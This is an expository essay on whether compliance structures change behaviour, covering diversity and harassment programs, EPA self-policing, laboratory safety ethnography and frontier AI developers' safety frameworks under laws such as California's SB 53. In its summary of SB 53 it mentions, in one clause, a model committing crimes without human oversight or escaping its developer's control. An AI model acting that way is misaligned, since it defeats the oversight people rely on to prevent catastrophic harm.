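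The results of diversity training also differed between contractors and other employers. Among other employers, the odds fell by 9 percent for white women and 11 percent for black women after training began. Among contractors, they rose by 11 percent for white women and 9 percent for black men. Kalev and colleagues suggest that contractors did better because the law pushes them to put somebody in charge of compliance. Managers may also have taken the course more seriously when an auditor could ask about the results. The data don't separate the two explanations.

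Early adopters got no better results from their programs than later adopters did, whether the researchers counted the first 15, 25 or 40 percent of adopters as early. This bears on the dispute over motive between Edelman and the strategic theorists, because sociologists often assume that early adopters believe in a practice while later ones follow the crowd. Either early adoption is a poor sign of sincerity, or an employer's sincerity does not improve the results of an ineffective program.

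### What the diversity study leaves open

The design controls well for stable differences between employers but less well for changes that coincide with adoption. A new chief executive who cares about diversity might appoint a committee and promote more women in the same year, and the committee's estimated effect would then include the executive's influence. Kalev and colleagues tested for this by checking whether anything unusual was already happening at a workplace two or three years before it adopted a program. The results barely changed, either in this test or when they dropped every employer that never adopted the program in question. These tests make a hidden cause less likely, although they could still miss the effect of a new executive who acted quickly.

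Statisticians have since found another weakness in this type of model. When employers adopt a program at different times, the model partly relies on comparing later adopters with earlier ones, as Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed in *Difference-in-Differences with Variation in Treatment Timing* (2021). If a program's benefits keep growing for years, the earlier adopters are still improving, so the later ones look worse by comparison. The study may therefore understate the effects of programs that work slowly.

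The share of women in management also doesn't measure compliance with the law, because Title VII doesn't require any particular share. An employer could raise it by discriminating less, by recruiting more widely, or by favoring women in some decisions. The study controls for special recruitment programs, so these don't explain the results for committees and staff, but its data don't show individual promotions. Its "management" category includes everyone above first-line supervisor, so the data also can't show whether anyone rose from lower to top management.

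In *The Mixed Effects of Online Diversity Training* (2019), Edward Chang and colleagues randomly assigned 3,016 employees of a global organization to a short online diversity course or an unrelated one. Random assignment removes most doubt about whether the course caused the differences they found. The course changed the attitudes of groups that had been less supportive of women at the start, but not their behavior at work. It did change some behavior among groups that already strongly supported women. A single short course is weak evidence about long programs with live instructors, but the result is consistent with the finding that training alone doesn't accomplish much.

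### Harassment training and grievance procedures

In *The Promise and Peril of Sexual Harassment Programs* (2019), Dobbin and Kalev used a similar method to study the measures that *Faragher* and *Ellerth* had encouraged, analyzing 805 companies over 32 years. They had no direct measure of harassment. Complaint counts are unreliable because a new complaint procedure could raise them by making people feel safe, or lower them by making people afraid. Dobbin and Kalev reasoned that women often quit after being harassed, so a program that reduces harassment should leave a company with more women in management.

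After companies introduced grievance procedures for harassment, the number of women in management tended to fall. Dobbin and Kalev cite surveys in which people who used these procedures often faced retaliation and were seldom satisfied with the outcome. The number of women in management rose after companies gave harassment training to managers, but fell after they gave it to all employees.

The researchers attribute the difference to what the courses teach. Training for all employees usually lists forbidden behavior and treats the men in the room as potential offenders, which can make them defensive. Training for managers treats them as people who will spot trouble and step in. This gives them something specific to do, so the result resembles the earlier one on assigned responsibility. But in the 2006 study, diversity training had nearly the same weak effects whether employers gave it to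 managers or to everyone, so training managers is evidently not enough if the course doesn't teach them what to do.

Programs also generally worked better in companies that already had more women in management. Dobbin and Kalev attribute this to women being more likely to believe complaints and less likely to resent the training. But they found signs of backlash against some groups of women in those same companies.

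The link between harassment and the number of women managers is the weakest part of the argument. Women leave jobs for many reasons, and a company may create a grievance procedure because of a scandal that was already driving them out. A good procedure could also speed up departures for a while if it exposed how bad things were. So the finding doesn't prove that grievance procedures increase harassment, but it does give judges a reason to doubt that having one shows reasonable care. If these procedures worked as the courts assumed, their average effect on the number of women managers should have been positive.

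### What Australian companies reported

In *Corporate Compliance Systems: Could They Make Any Difference?* (2009), Christine Parker and Vibeke Nielsen examined the steps between having a formal compliance program and obeying the law. They surveyed 999 large Australian businesses about competition and consumer protection law, which forbids practices such as price fixing and misleading advertising. They compared each business's formal elements, such as a compliance manual or a designated officer, with what it said it did in practice to manage compliance.

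Businesses with more formal compliance elements reported somewhat better practice, but those elements alone did not guarantee it. Managers' values and the resources available for compliance also mattered. This result is more encouraging than that of the study of OSHA violations, but the outcome was also much easier to achieve, since a business may manage compliance well on paper and in meetings and still fix prices.

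The survey relied on businesses' descriptions of themselves. A respondent who wants a company to look good will probably describe both its program and its practice favorably, which alone would create a correlation between the two. The survey also covered only one period, so it can't show whether the formal elements improved practice or whether well-run companies build more of them. Its main contribution is showing that formal structures usually exist alongside at least some real activity, which counts against the view that most are empty.

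### Self-policing under the Clean Air Act

The most informative test of a promise to self-police concerns American air pollution. The Audit Policy of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), set out in *Incentives for Self-Policing* (EPA, 2000), can reduce penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. A company that finds a violation through a systematic audit and reports it within 21 days can avoid the entire punitive part of the penalty, though the agency may still collect whatever the company saved by breaking the rule.

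This is close to the credit for audits that Arlen and Kraakman's argument supports. It also demands more of a company than many voluntary programs do, because the company must report a violation to an agency that might never have found it. Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, point out that a company could join one EPA waste-reduction program by filling out a short online form and then invest nothing. Another program gave its members posters, flags and vehicle signs regardless of their results. A regulator can learn very little from membership in programs like these, since a careless company can join as easily as a careful one.

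Toffel and Short found that facilities that reported violations and committed to self-police later had, on average, fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators scrutinized them less. But the improvement appeared only at facilities with clean past records, and regulators did not clearly relax their scrutiny of facilities with poor records.

This suggests that regulators were fairly good at deciding whom to trust. They already knew each facility's history, so they could do this without measuring the quality of its internal audits. The gains at facilities with clean records are also more impressive because those facilities had less room to improve.

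*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examined when facilities keep their promises to self-police. It used data from 1993 to 2003 on industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, and tested whether facilities that had made this commitment were more likely to pass later inspections without a violation.

Facilities that disclose violations differ from those that don't. They may be larger, for example, or have been inspected more often. The researchers therefore matched facilities that disclosed with similar ones that had not, then compared their later inspections. Matching makes the comparison fairer but the sample smaller, because it discards facilities that have no good counterpart.

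Facilities that had committed to self-police were more likely to follow through if regulators closely monitored them and their competitors. They were also more likely to follow through if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions.

Self-policing worked best under heavy inspection but without a direct threat. Short and Toffel's explanation is that a facility that signs up because the agency has threatened it does so to make the threat go away, and has little reason to continue afterward. When a facility and its competitors are inspected often, however, its managers can be confident that rivals can't save money by cheating, so managers who want to obey the law can afford to.

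A simpler explanation for the result about threats is that facilities that joined under threat may have been worse run from the start, since regulators presumably threaten those they suspect of breaking the law. Matching can't correct for differences that don't appear in the data, such as an incompetent plant manager, or a newly hired environmental engineer at a facility that joined without being threatened.

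Inspectors may also have trusted facilities that had come forward, looked less carefully, and found fewer violations. It is somewhat reassuring that releases of toxic pollution also fell in the earlier study, since those depend less on an inspector's attitude.

Short and Toffel again found that facilities with poor records were significantly less likely to follow through on commitments to regulate themselves. They conclude that self-regulation can't replace traditional enforcement and is a poor way to reform struggling organizations. Prosecutors, however, may give a company credit for a compliance program it built after an investigation began. Such a company has usually just acquired a bad record, and in the study, new commitments were least reliable at facilities with bad records. Corporate fraud differs from industrial pollution in many ways, but a prosecutor should probably want to see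 more from such a company than a new program.

### What the reviews conclude

Toffel and Short summarize research on self-regulation up to 2008. Most studies found little connection between joining a program and measurable improvement, though some found that programs with outside monitoring and certification improved compliance or performance. Toffel and Short also cite a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of separate studies) of voluntary environmental programs, which found that participants did not improve more than nonparticipants.

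The American chemical industry set up a program called Responsible Care after the 1984 disaster at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. Andrew King and Michael Lenox reported in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that its members were improving their environmental performance more slowly than other chemical companies. At the time, no outsider checked whether members followed the program's codes, and the industry association didn't expel those that ignored them. A company with a poor record could therefore use membership to improve its reputation without changing its practices.

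The chapter *Compliance Management Systems: Do They Make a Difference?* (2021), by Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash, reviews research on the internal systems companies use to list their legal duties, assign people to meet them, track progress and correct failures. The studies come from fields such as the environment, workplace safety and finance. They found that companies with certain types of system had fewer violations and managed risk better, but that the effects were modest. Coglianese and Nash concluded that compliance in a large organization also depends on managers' attitudes and the organization's culture.

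This conclusion is more favorable than McKendall and colleagues' result or the meta-analysis of voluntary programs, partly because a system that tracks each legal duty and who is meeting it does more than a code of ethics or membership in an industry program. It also fits the diversity study, in which structures with assigned responsibility did better than the rest. But much of the underlying research compares companies that chose a system with companies that didn't. Well-managed companies are more likely to choose one, so even the modest benefit may be an overestimate.

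### The conditions that recur

Three conditions recur in the studies with positive results. A specific person or group is responsible for the outcome, someone outside the organization inspects it, and the organization had a good record before it adopted the structure.

The evidence for assigned responsibility comes mainly from diversity programs. It covers many employers over a long period and holds up under several checks, but one group of researchers produced most of it. The harassment study and the review of compliance systems are consistent with this evidence but do not directly test the effect of assigning responsibility. The seven diversity programs also differed in ways other than whether they put someone in charge. Committees, for example, may have worked because they brought together people from different departments who could see where women and minorities stopped advancing.

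Outside inspection has the broadest support, because the evidence for it comes from both employment and pollution. Some of that support is experimental. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared workplaces in dangerous industries that California's safety agency had randomly chosen for inspection with similar workplaces it had not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4 percent at the chosen workplaces relative to the others.

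That experiment shows that inspections work, but not that they make internal structures work. A plant that fixes its ventilation because it fears an inspector would do the same without a compliance program. Better evidence that the two reinforce each other comes from diversity training, which did more among federal contractors, and from self-policing, which had its clearest benefits at heavily inspected facilities. Neither finding is conclusive, but both are reasons against a common bargain in which a company adopts an internal program and the regulator inspects it less often. Some regulators made that bargain with self-policing facilities that had clean records. It saves inspectors' time but could remove one of the conditions under which self-policing worked.

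The evidence on prior record is narrower, since it comes from two studies of the same EPA policy by the same researchers. It suggests that a compliance structure helps most in organizations that were already inclined to obey, much as the online diversity course changed behavior only among people who already supported women. A regulator can still use such structures to improve compliance at companies with good records, but would need ordinary enforcement for those with bad ones.

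A company can't easily fake its record, which a regulator can look up, or the frequency of its inspections, which the regulator decides. Assigned responsibility is easier to fake, because a company can appoint an officer with no power. Kalev and colleagues recorded only whether a workplace had a committee or full-time staff, so their averages combine people who could change a promotion decision with people who could not. The gains may therefore have been larger where the staff had influence and close to zero where they did not.

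## How staff make a formal structure work or leave it empty, with evidence from research laboratories

Two units of the same organization can have the same policy and behave differently, because people in each unit decide how to apply it. They judge whether a rule covers a particular case, whether a breach is worth mentioning, and whether to tell the boss. Averages across hundreds of employers can't show these decisions, so some researchers spend years inside a single organization to watch them.

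University research laboratories suit this kind of study. The principal investigator, the professor who runs a laboratory, chooses its projects and usually raises its money. Safety officers know more about the regulations, but they rank lower and can seldom give a professor orders. Huising and Silbey (2013), in *Constructing Consequences for Noncompliance*, note that most organizations have people in a position similar to the professor's, such as executives, physicians, or employees with valuable connections to clients.

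On October 30, 2008, university inspectors visited Patrick Harran's temporary chemistry laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Six days later, the chemical safety officer sent him a report with 31 findings. Most concerned problems such as missing warning signs and poor labels on waste, but the inspectors also found too much flammable liquid and researchers without lab coats. About two months after the visit, Sheri Sangji, a 23-year-old technician, was using a syringe to handle a chemical that ignites in air when the plunger came out. She was not wearing a lab coat, and she died of her burns.

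According to Basbug, Cavicchi and Silbey, nobody had fixed the problems, and the safety staff had not followed up. Prosecutors charged both Harran and the university. They dropped the case against the university after it accepted responsibility for the laboratory's conditions, and Harran avoided a trial by reaching an agreement with them in 2014.

The inspection program did much of its job. Inspectors noticed the missing lab coats and reported them in writing. But the report was only useful if Harran acted on it or someone came back to insist that he did. No one knows why the plunger came out, so it's uncertain how much a second visit would have helped.

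### Eastern University

Huising and Silbey's main evidence comes from a private research university they call Eastern. They and a team of other ethnographers worked there from 2001 to 2007, attending meetings, interviewing staff and spending time in some of the university's 500-plus laboratories.

In 1999, EPA inspectors recorded over 3,000 violations at Eastern in five days. The university had no history of spills or toxic releases, and both sides considered all but one violation minor. The agency's larger complaint was that it couldn't tell who was responsible for compliance. Some laboratories had no accidents but couldn't show what they did to prevent them. In a court settlement, Eastern admitted no wrongdoing and promised to build, within five years, a management system of the kind Coglianese and Nash reviewed.

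The new system made professors legally responsible for safety in their laboratories. A student or technician in each laboratory would check it weekly, and professional staff would inspect it twice a year. The settlement also required Eastern to describe the consequences of breaking the rules. A committee of professors, lawyers, administrators and safety staff spent hundreds of hours negotiating these consequences, and the guidelines grew from two pages to twelve.

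| Incident | Main features | Possible responses |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Unintentional and isolated, with no harm or immediate risk | Discussion, oral warning, retraining |
| Moderately serious | Repeated to a limited extent, or a moderate risk | Oral or written warning, peer review, suspension of the activity |
| Very serious | Intentional, persistent, or a cause of significant harm or risk | Anything from peer review to closing the laboratory or dismissal |

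The committee decided that staff would keep no written record of a minor incident unless an official inspection found it. The weekly checks would also stay out of the database. But under the committee's definitions, a minor incident can become more serious if it is repeated, and without a record nobody can show that it was. One committee member pointed out that a person could get five oral warnings from five people for the same problem and never have to fix it.

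As a result, a laboratory with a clean file could have had no lapses, or colleagues could have corrected dozens of them on the spot. The scientists wanted it this way because they feared that the system would automatically escalate small mistakes. Their fear was reasonable, since a student who expects a permanent record for an unlabeled jar has a reason to hide the jar. A quiet word may well get the jar labeled sooner, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell how often people forget.

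Staff were reluctant to press professors even about problems they knew of. A facilities coordinator half-jokingly described to the committee how a complaint would move up. At each stage the professor says "don't bother me," until the complaint reaches a department committee, which Huising and Silbey point out is made up of other professors. The head of radiation protection could recall only three cases in more than 25 years that had reached the university-wide committee. In one, the president recommended dismissing a scientist who had deliberately broken the rules and said so in an email. Dismissal was therefore possible, but the small number of cases could mean either that serious violations were rare or that staff rarely pursued them.

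The records could also make a professor look worse than he was. Many recurring violations involved broken eyewash stations and fume hoods, which only the university's slow facilities office could repair. Crowding often came from a shortage of space. Scientists complained that the administrative staff also had a "don't bother me" attitude.

Huising and Silbey conclude that the system mostly shielded professors from the consequences of violations. They also think it made laboratories safer, because safety staff surrounded the professors, watched for problems and fixed many themselves. The evidence for the first claim is better. Their analysis relies mainly on notes from committee meetings and includes no count of accidents or exposures before and after the change. Eastern already had a clean accident record, so any improvement would have been hard to detect. If they are right that the system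 made laboratories safer, safety depends on staff who keep returning to the laboratories, which nobody did at UCLA.

### What a safety database leaves out

*The illusion of accountability* (Silbey and Agrawal, 2011) reports on two years of observing people at a university design a database for monitoring laboratory hazards. The participants wanted information about the laboratories but feared that others would misuse it. Silbey and Agrawal found that this combination defeated the database's basic purpose of letting the organization know what was happening inside it.

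*Fear and Desire in Systems Design* (Agrawal, 2008), a doctoral thesis based on a year of observation, describes how a university created a safety database. The people involved wanted it to hold staff accountable, save time and allow comparisons between units, and these aims conflicted. For example, they asked for drop-down menus to save time, then worried that menus would oversimplify what happened in a laboratory, so the designers added boxes for free text. But free text takes longer to enter and is hard to count or compare. Each change led to demands for others, and the final design was a compromise that departed from the original goals.

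A database can therefore mislead even if every entry in it is true. A manager who sees thousands of orderly entries may believe she knows what goes on at the bench, even though the designers left out the information people most feared to share, which at Eastern would include the minor lapses.

An audit can have the same weakness. Before the audit that would certify Eastern's compliance with the settlement, the safety staff held a practice round and chose known poor performers for the interviews. They wanted to see how badly these people would do and to make the official auditors less likely to pick them later. The official audit found full compliance, in the sense that the system was well designed. It also found that many professors and some administrators did not know the system well, but this counted for less because the system included ways to identify those people and respond.

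### Why some gap always remains

*Accountability infrastructures* (Huising and Silbey, 2021) argues that some gap between rule and practice is unavoidable, because the writers of a general rule can't foresee every situation it will apply to. On this view, an organization complies if its practice stays within an acceptable range around the rule, and it needs people who continually work to keep it there. Research on symbolic compliance, by contrast, often treats a gap as a sign that something has gone wrong.

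In *Governing the gap* (2011), Huising and Silbey describe Eastern, a university in a city that required exits and main corridors to be "free of obstruction" but let inspectors decide which obstructions were dangerous enough to remove. Eastern's laboratories were short of space, so their corridors held bicycles, freezers and centrifuges. An inspector had recently emptied a whole building until the corridors satisfied him, an interruption that can ruin experiments in progress. A safety coordinator whom scientists kept asking for advice asked the university's safety specialist how many feet had to be clear. The specialist had no number to give him, because he judged each corridor by its building, the people in it and what they did there.

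Eastern had created the new job of coordinator to help departments comply. The specialists mostly ignored the coordinators, who knew laboratories but had little training in particular hazards. The official checklist didn't help much either. One item was whether chemicals were stored "appropriately when not in use," but the checklist didn't define "appropriately" or "not in use."

A senior administrator started weekly meetings where the coordinators could complain about difficult scientists. Within half an hour of the first one, they were comparing compliance problems instead, and they continued to do so for several years. One problem was what scientists could pour down the drain. The coordinators

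1. described to each other what they had seen in their departments;
2. asked anyone who might know more, whatever that person's rank or office;
3. combined the answers, which sometimes conflicted;
4. wrote a general policy with variations for local conditions.

This took months, partly because they had to learn how the university had constructed and renovated its buildings over several decades. Scientists could follow the resulting advice, which came with a reason.

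Huising and Silbey think such work requires pressure from outside the organization, unscheduled time, and managers who don't supervise every step. These conditions are fragile. At Eastern, senior managers did not notice the work that kept the laboratories close to compliance, so a manager looking for savings could easily have cut the time it needed.

Eastern was also a favorable case. The researchers chose it because its leaders were committed to environmental safety and had funded the project amply. The case shows that capable staff can keep the gap small, but not that they usually do. In their 2021 review of studies of many organizations, Huising and Silbey found little evidence that organizations experiment with different ways of complying. One reason is that regulators and senior managers prefer a single, stable account of compliance, and an honest report of local variation can look like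 disorder.

Huising and Silbey's challenge to the symbolic account is narrow. They dispute that a gap between rule and practice is enough to show that a structure is merely symbolic. An observer also has to find out who decided to depart from the rule, and why. Edelman never said that a symbolic structure had to be empty, and Huising and Silbey agree that some are. In their view, a structure becomes window-dressing when higher-status people resist or reverse compliance staff's decisions. They cite Volkswagen and Wells Fargo, which broke the law despite having large compliance operations.

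### How people inside see the regulator

People in the same workplace can see the same regulator differently. Gray and Silbey (2014), in *Governing Inside the Organization*, used fieldwork in trucking, manufacturing and scientific research to study how employees think about regulators. They found that employees saw the regulator as a threat, an ally or an obstacle, and that these views varied with employees' expertise, their freedom to organize their work, and how often they dealt with regulators.

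Eastern offers plausible examples of all three. The administrators who negotiated the settlement saw the EPA as a threat that could bring fines and embarrassment. A professor who was an expert on the chemicals in the laboratory saw an inspector who might stop an experiment as an obstacle. Some of the safety staff saw the EPA as a potential ally. The head of radiation protection hoped the audit would go well, but not so well that the university stopped improving. He added that some colleagues wanted a poor result because it would bring them more resources.

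These views probably affect what people do with a rule. Someone who fears the regulator has a reason to keep spotless records, and someone who sees the regulator as an obstacle will hand the paperwork to an assistant. A safety officer who sees the regulator as an ally can use a critical inspection report to win an argument with a dean. Gray and Silbey propose the link between these views and actual compliance as a hypothesis for others to test.

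A professor can ignore a rule because she is powerful, but employees at the bottom, such as machine operators, have less choice in how they respond and may break rules because they lack the power to object. Huising and Silbey's review cites studies in which workers lacked the authority or job security to question unsafe practices, and in which employers pressured them to break rules and conceal it.

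Responses vary by discipline as well as by rank. Silbey found that biologists and chemists responded in distinctive ways to inspections and required training, and describes scientists changing their laboratory routines where one might have expected resistance. So people with a lot of autonomy don't always use it to avoid rules.

### Telling adaptation from evasion

If some departures from a rule are good compliance work, anyone who breaks a rule can claim to be adapting it. Sincerity doesn't show that a departure is good compliance work. The complaint handlers who treated sexual harassment as a personality clash were also fitting a legal rule to local circumstances, and they apparently thought the result was fair.

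A better test is whether the new practice still serves the rule's purpose. Corridors must be kept clear so that people can get out of a building and firefighters can get in. A freezer against the wall of a wide corridor with two exits may do no harm, but the same freezer beside the only exit could trap people. An observer needs technical knowledge to judge this, but doesn't need to know anyone's motives. The test is less useful when people disagree about a rule's purpose, as they often do with discrimination law.

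The pattern of exceptions can also help distinguish adaptation from evasion. If staff are adapting rules to hazards, the exceptions should follow differences in hazards, and some laboratories should end up with stricter requirements than the written ones. Evasion is more likely if the exceptions only loosen the rules, and most go to famous professors or appear just before deadlines. Suppose a university grants 40 exceptions in a year, and 30 go to its ten best-funded laboratories. That could be reasonable if those laboratories have unusual equipment, but it looks like a privilege if their equipment and chemicals are much like everyone else's.

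Based on Huising and Silbey's point about window-dressing, an observer can also ask whether compliance staff have ever refused a powerful person and had the refusal upheld. A record with no overturned refusals is not reassuring by itself, because staff who expect to be overruled will stop refusing.

Whether staff write down an exception and the reason for it is a useful test of good faith only if the regulator accepts documented exceptions that serve the rule's purpose. Staff who keep their exceptions secret would then have less of an excuse. If regulators instead treat every local variation as a violation, honest staff will hide their adaptations along with everyone else.

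Accident records are often too sparse to show whether staff adapt rules carefully or evade them. Suppose serious accidents happen once in 1,000 laboratory-years where staff adapt rules carefully and once in 500 where they evade them. A university with 500 laboratories would have no serious accidents in a year about 61 percent of the time in the first case and 37 percent in the second. One accident-free year would raise the odds that staff are careful by a factor of only about 1.6. Five such years would raise them by a factor of about 12, but five in a single laboratory would barely change them. Near misses are more common than accidents, but an observer learns about them only if people report them.

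Careful adaptation can also become dangerous without anyone intending it. Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes how engineers and managers at NASA and its contractor repeatedly found damage to the seals on the space shuttle's booster rockets and judged the risk acceptable each time. Each judgment made the next one easier, until a seal failed in 1986 and seven astronauts died. An observer should therefore compare current practice with the rule's original purpose rather than with what people accepted last year.

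### How empty structures change over time

A structure that an organization adopts for show can later become real. In *From Ritual to Reality* (2010), András Tilcsik studied a government agency in a post-Communist country that formally adopted a new budgeting policy while its established officials went on allocating money much as before. To keep up appearances, the agency hired people who understood the new policy. These newcomers believed in it, and as they replaced the established officials, they put it into practice.

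This resembles what Edelman observed about personnel offices, whose staff became advocates for employee rights inside the firm. Even a cynical organization needs some competent people to make a structure look convincing, and competent people often care about their work. But the newcomers in Tilcsik's study also gained enough influence to change how the agency worked, and many compliance officers never gain that much. Turnover can also weaken a structure. Much of what Eastern's coordinators knew came from their contacts and conversations, and a university could lose that knowledge if several coordinators left at once.

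A formal structure can also take effect because someone suddenly enforces it. Tim Hallett spent two years in an urban elementary school for *The Myth Incarnate* (2010). The school had long accepted accountability in principle, but it had little effect on how teachers ran their classrooms. When a new principal began to enforce it, the teachers lost much of their autonomy and described the result as "turmoil."

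Hallett's study suggests that closing the gap between rules and practice is not always an improvement. While a rule goes unenforced, nobody finds out whether it fits the work, and people build routines that depend on ignoring it. Strictly enforcing the corridor rule at Eastern would have emptied laboratories, whether or not it made anyone safer. A manager who wants to revive an old rule would do well to find out first why people stopped following it.

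Other empty structures do harm for as long as they last. In *The Dangers of Decoupling* (2010), Tammy MacLean and Michael Behnam examined a large financial services company whose compliance program was separate from its core business. The program made the company look legitimate to outsiders, but employees saw that it had little to do with how the company made money and did not take it seriously. Misconduct became routine, and the company eventually lost the good reputation the program had helped protect.

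This suggests that an empty program can be worse than none. Employees who watch managers ignore a written rule learn that the managers will tolerate violations, while outsiders who see the program may relax their scrutiny. But the study covers only one company, where serious misconduct had occurred, so it can't show how often empty programs lead to misconduct.

Early on, the agency in Tilcsik's study and the financial company in MacLean and Behnam's might have looked alike, since each had a formal policy that people ignored in their main work. But people who believed in the agency's policy eventually gained control over its budgets, while the company's compliance program never gained comparable influence over the business it was supposed to restrain.

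## How AI developers' own safety rules are entering the law

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, set up internal safety functions before any law required them. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group that makes recommendations on releasing models, and the board of the foundation that controls the company has a Safety and Security Committee. Anthropic created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer, and Google DeepMind has an internal council on the safety of advanced AI. Developers also report having incident response plans and teams that test models for dangerous abilities.

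Several AI developers have published safety frameworks, which state what risks the developer tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. The first appeared in 2023, and California made them compulsory for large developers in 2025. Safety frameworks thus gained legal weight through legislation in two years, while employers' grievance procedures gained it slowly, as one judge after another accepted them.

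### How a safety framework works

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is a typical example. It sorts models into tiers by the harm they could help cause and has four main steps.

1. OpenAI sets a threshold. A model reaches the second of three tiers for biological and chemical weapons, for example, if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat.
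2. OpenAI tests the model before release. The tests measure skills that stand in for the dangerous ability, since nobody can safely test whether a novice would build a weapon. If the scores are high enough, OpenAI looks at further evidence, such as attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model.
3. OpenAI adds safeguards, such as software that detects dangerous requests. It doesn't release the model if the remaining risk is still above an acceptable level.
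4. OpenAI signs off on the release by documenting why the remaining risk is acceptable, drawing on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations.

Whether a model has reached a threshold is "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence." This is sensible, because the tests are imperfect and a model may turn out to be more capable with better tools. OpenAI reports that it has sometimes treated a model as having reached a threshold only because it couldn't rule this out. But when a rule calls for a holistic judgment, it is hard for an outsider to prove that a developer has broken it.

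### What each instrument requires

| Instrument | What it asks of companies | State in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Publish and follow a framework, report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| Code of practice (European Union) | Write a framework, report on each model to the EU's AI Office | Voluntary to sign, fines possible under the underlying law since August 2026 |
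| RAISE Act (New York) | Much the same as SB 53 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Much the same as SB 53, plus a yearly independent audit | Takes effect January 1, 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| SB 813 (California) | Nothing compulsory for developers, but an audit can count as evidence in court | Signed September 9, 2026, with criteria for auditors due by 2028 |
| AB 1405 (California) | AI auditors must register with the state | Signed September 2026, with the registry due by 2029 |
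| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Signed September 29, 2026, not enforceable |

GovBuddy's *SB 53* reprints the California law. The law's main duties fall on developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million the year before. These developers' safety frameworks must cover ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors and internal governance. The law concerns catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks that a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The model could do so by helping someone with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes without human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

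A developer releasing a new model must publish summaries of its risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It may not make a materially false statement about following its framework, but a reasonable statement made in good faith is exempt. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 also requires an anonymous internal reporting channel that avoids some of the problems with ordinary complaint hotlines. The developer must give the reporting employee monthly updates and show reports to its officers and directors every quarter. If an employee proves that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. But these protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious incidents. Other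 employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

The European code, published in July 2025, explains how developers of the most capable models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but companies that follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that don't sign must show compliance another way. The European Commission can fine violators up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue, a much greater threat than California's $1 million.

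New York's law closely resembles California's but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Illinois went further by imposing an audit duty on large developers. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the duty begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Law firms disagree about which other duties do not begin until 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and Wilson Sonsini include the duty to have a framework, while McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* lists transparency reporting instead.

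The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists what an Illinois auditor must report: whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, an explanation of any important deviations, and a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls. That assessment must cover the "empowerment of senior personnel" who carry out the framework. An auditor who takes this requirement seriously could expose officers who have a title but no power, which is a common weakness of compliance structures.

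However, DLA Piper (2026) notes that the law does not define internal controls. The law also lets the developer remove trade secrets and security-sensitive material from the audit report before sending it to the state. Auditors are supposed to follow generally accepted auditing standards, but business groups told California legislators that AI auditing is "virtually non-existent" and lacks comprehensive standards. Auditors and the developers who pay them will therefore probably have much influence over what counts as good internal controls, as personnel managers once decided what equal opportunity meant.

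California's AB 1405 regulates AI auditors. From January 2029, auditors must register before selling covered AI audits in the state, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405*. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, or audit a company if a financial or other interest would impair their independence.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the least legally demanding. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes the companies' promises as voluntary.

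### When a company writes the rule it must follow

SB 53 builds on industry practice. In its findings, the legislature noted that major developers had already made frameworks "an industry best practice," though not all of them reported enough. The law requires each developer to describe how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices." OpenAI in turn reports that its framework draws on industry best practices and on an earlier proposal by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

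The same ideas may now move into federal law. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed a national framework built on the "emerging consensus" in state laws. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the proposal appeared alongside a bipartisan draft bill in Congress. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three state laws already amount to a national standard in practice. If Congress followed OpenAI's proposal, a practice that developers invented would have become state law and then federal law, and lawmakers at each stage could cite the previous one as evidence of agreement.

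Under SB 53, each developer writes much of its own legal duty and can later revise it. This adds a more specific risk to the legal endogeneity that Edelman described.

Suppose two developers release models that score 25 percent on a test for help with biological weapons. One had promised in its safety framework not to release any model that scored above 20 percent until an outside laboratory approved the safeguards, but it released the model without that approval. The other had promised to weigh all the evidence, and it did. The Attorney General could sue the first developer for breaking its framework but probably not the second, even if the two models are equally dangerous. The first developer's lawyers would then have good reason to remove the 20 percent limit from the next draft of its framework.

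SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it approaches using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. OpenAI cautiously writes in its framework that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts," including independent evaluators. A company that uses "may" can release a model without any outside evaluation and still follow its framework, but the law requires it to disclose at release how far outside evaluators were involved.

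Other parts of the framework are easier to enforce. OpenAI commits to assess the framework at least once every 12 months, to publish important changes within 30 days, and to decide every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models. An auditor could check these mostly procedural commitments from dated records, but would have much more trouble checking whether the company judged a model's dangers correctly.

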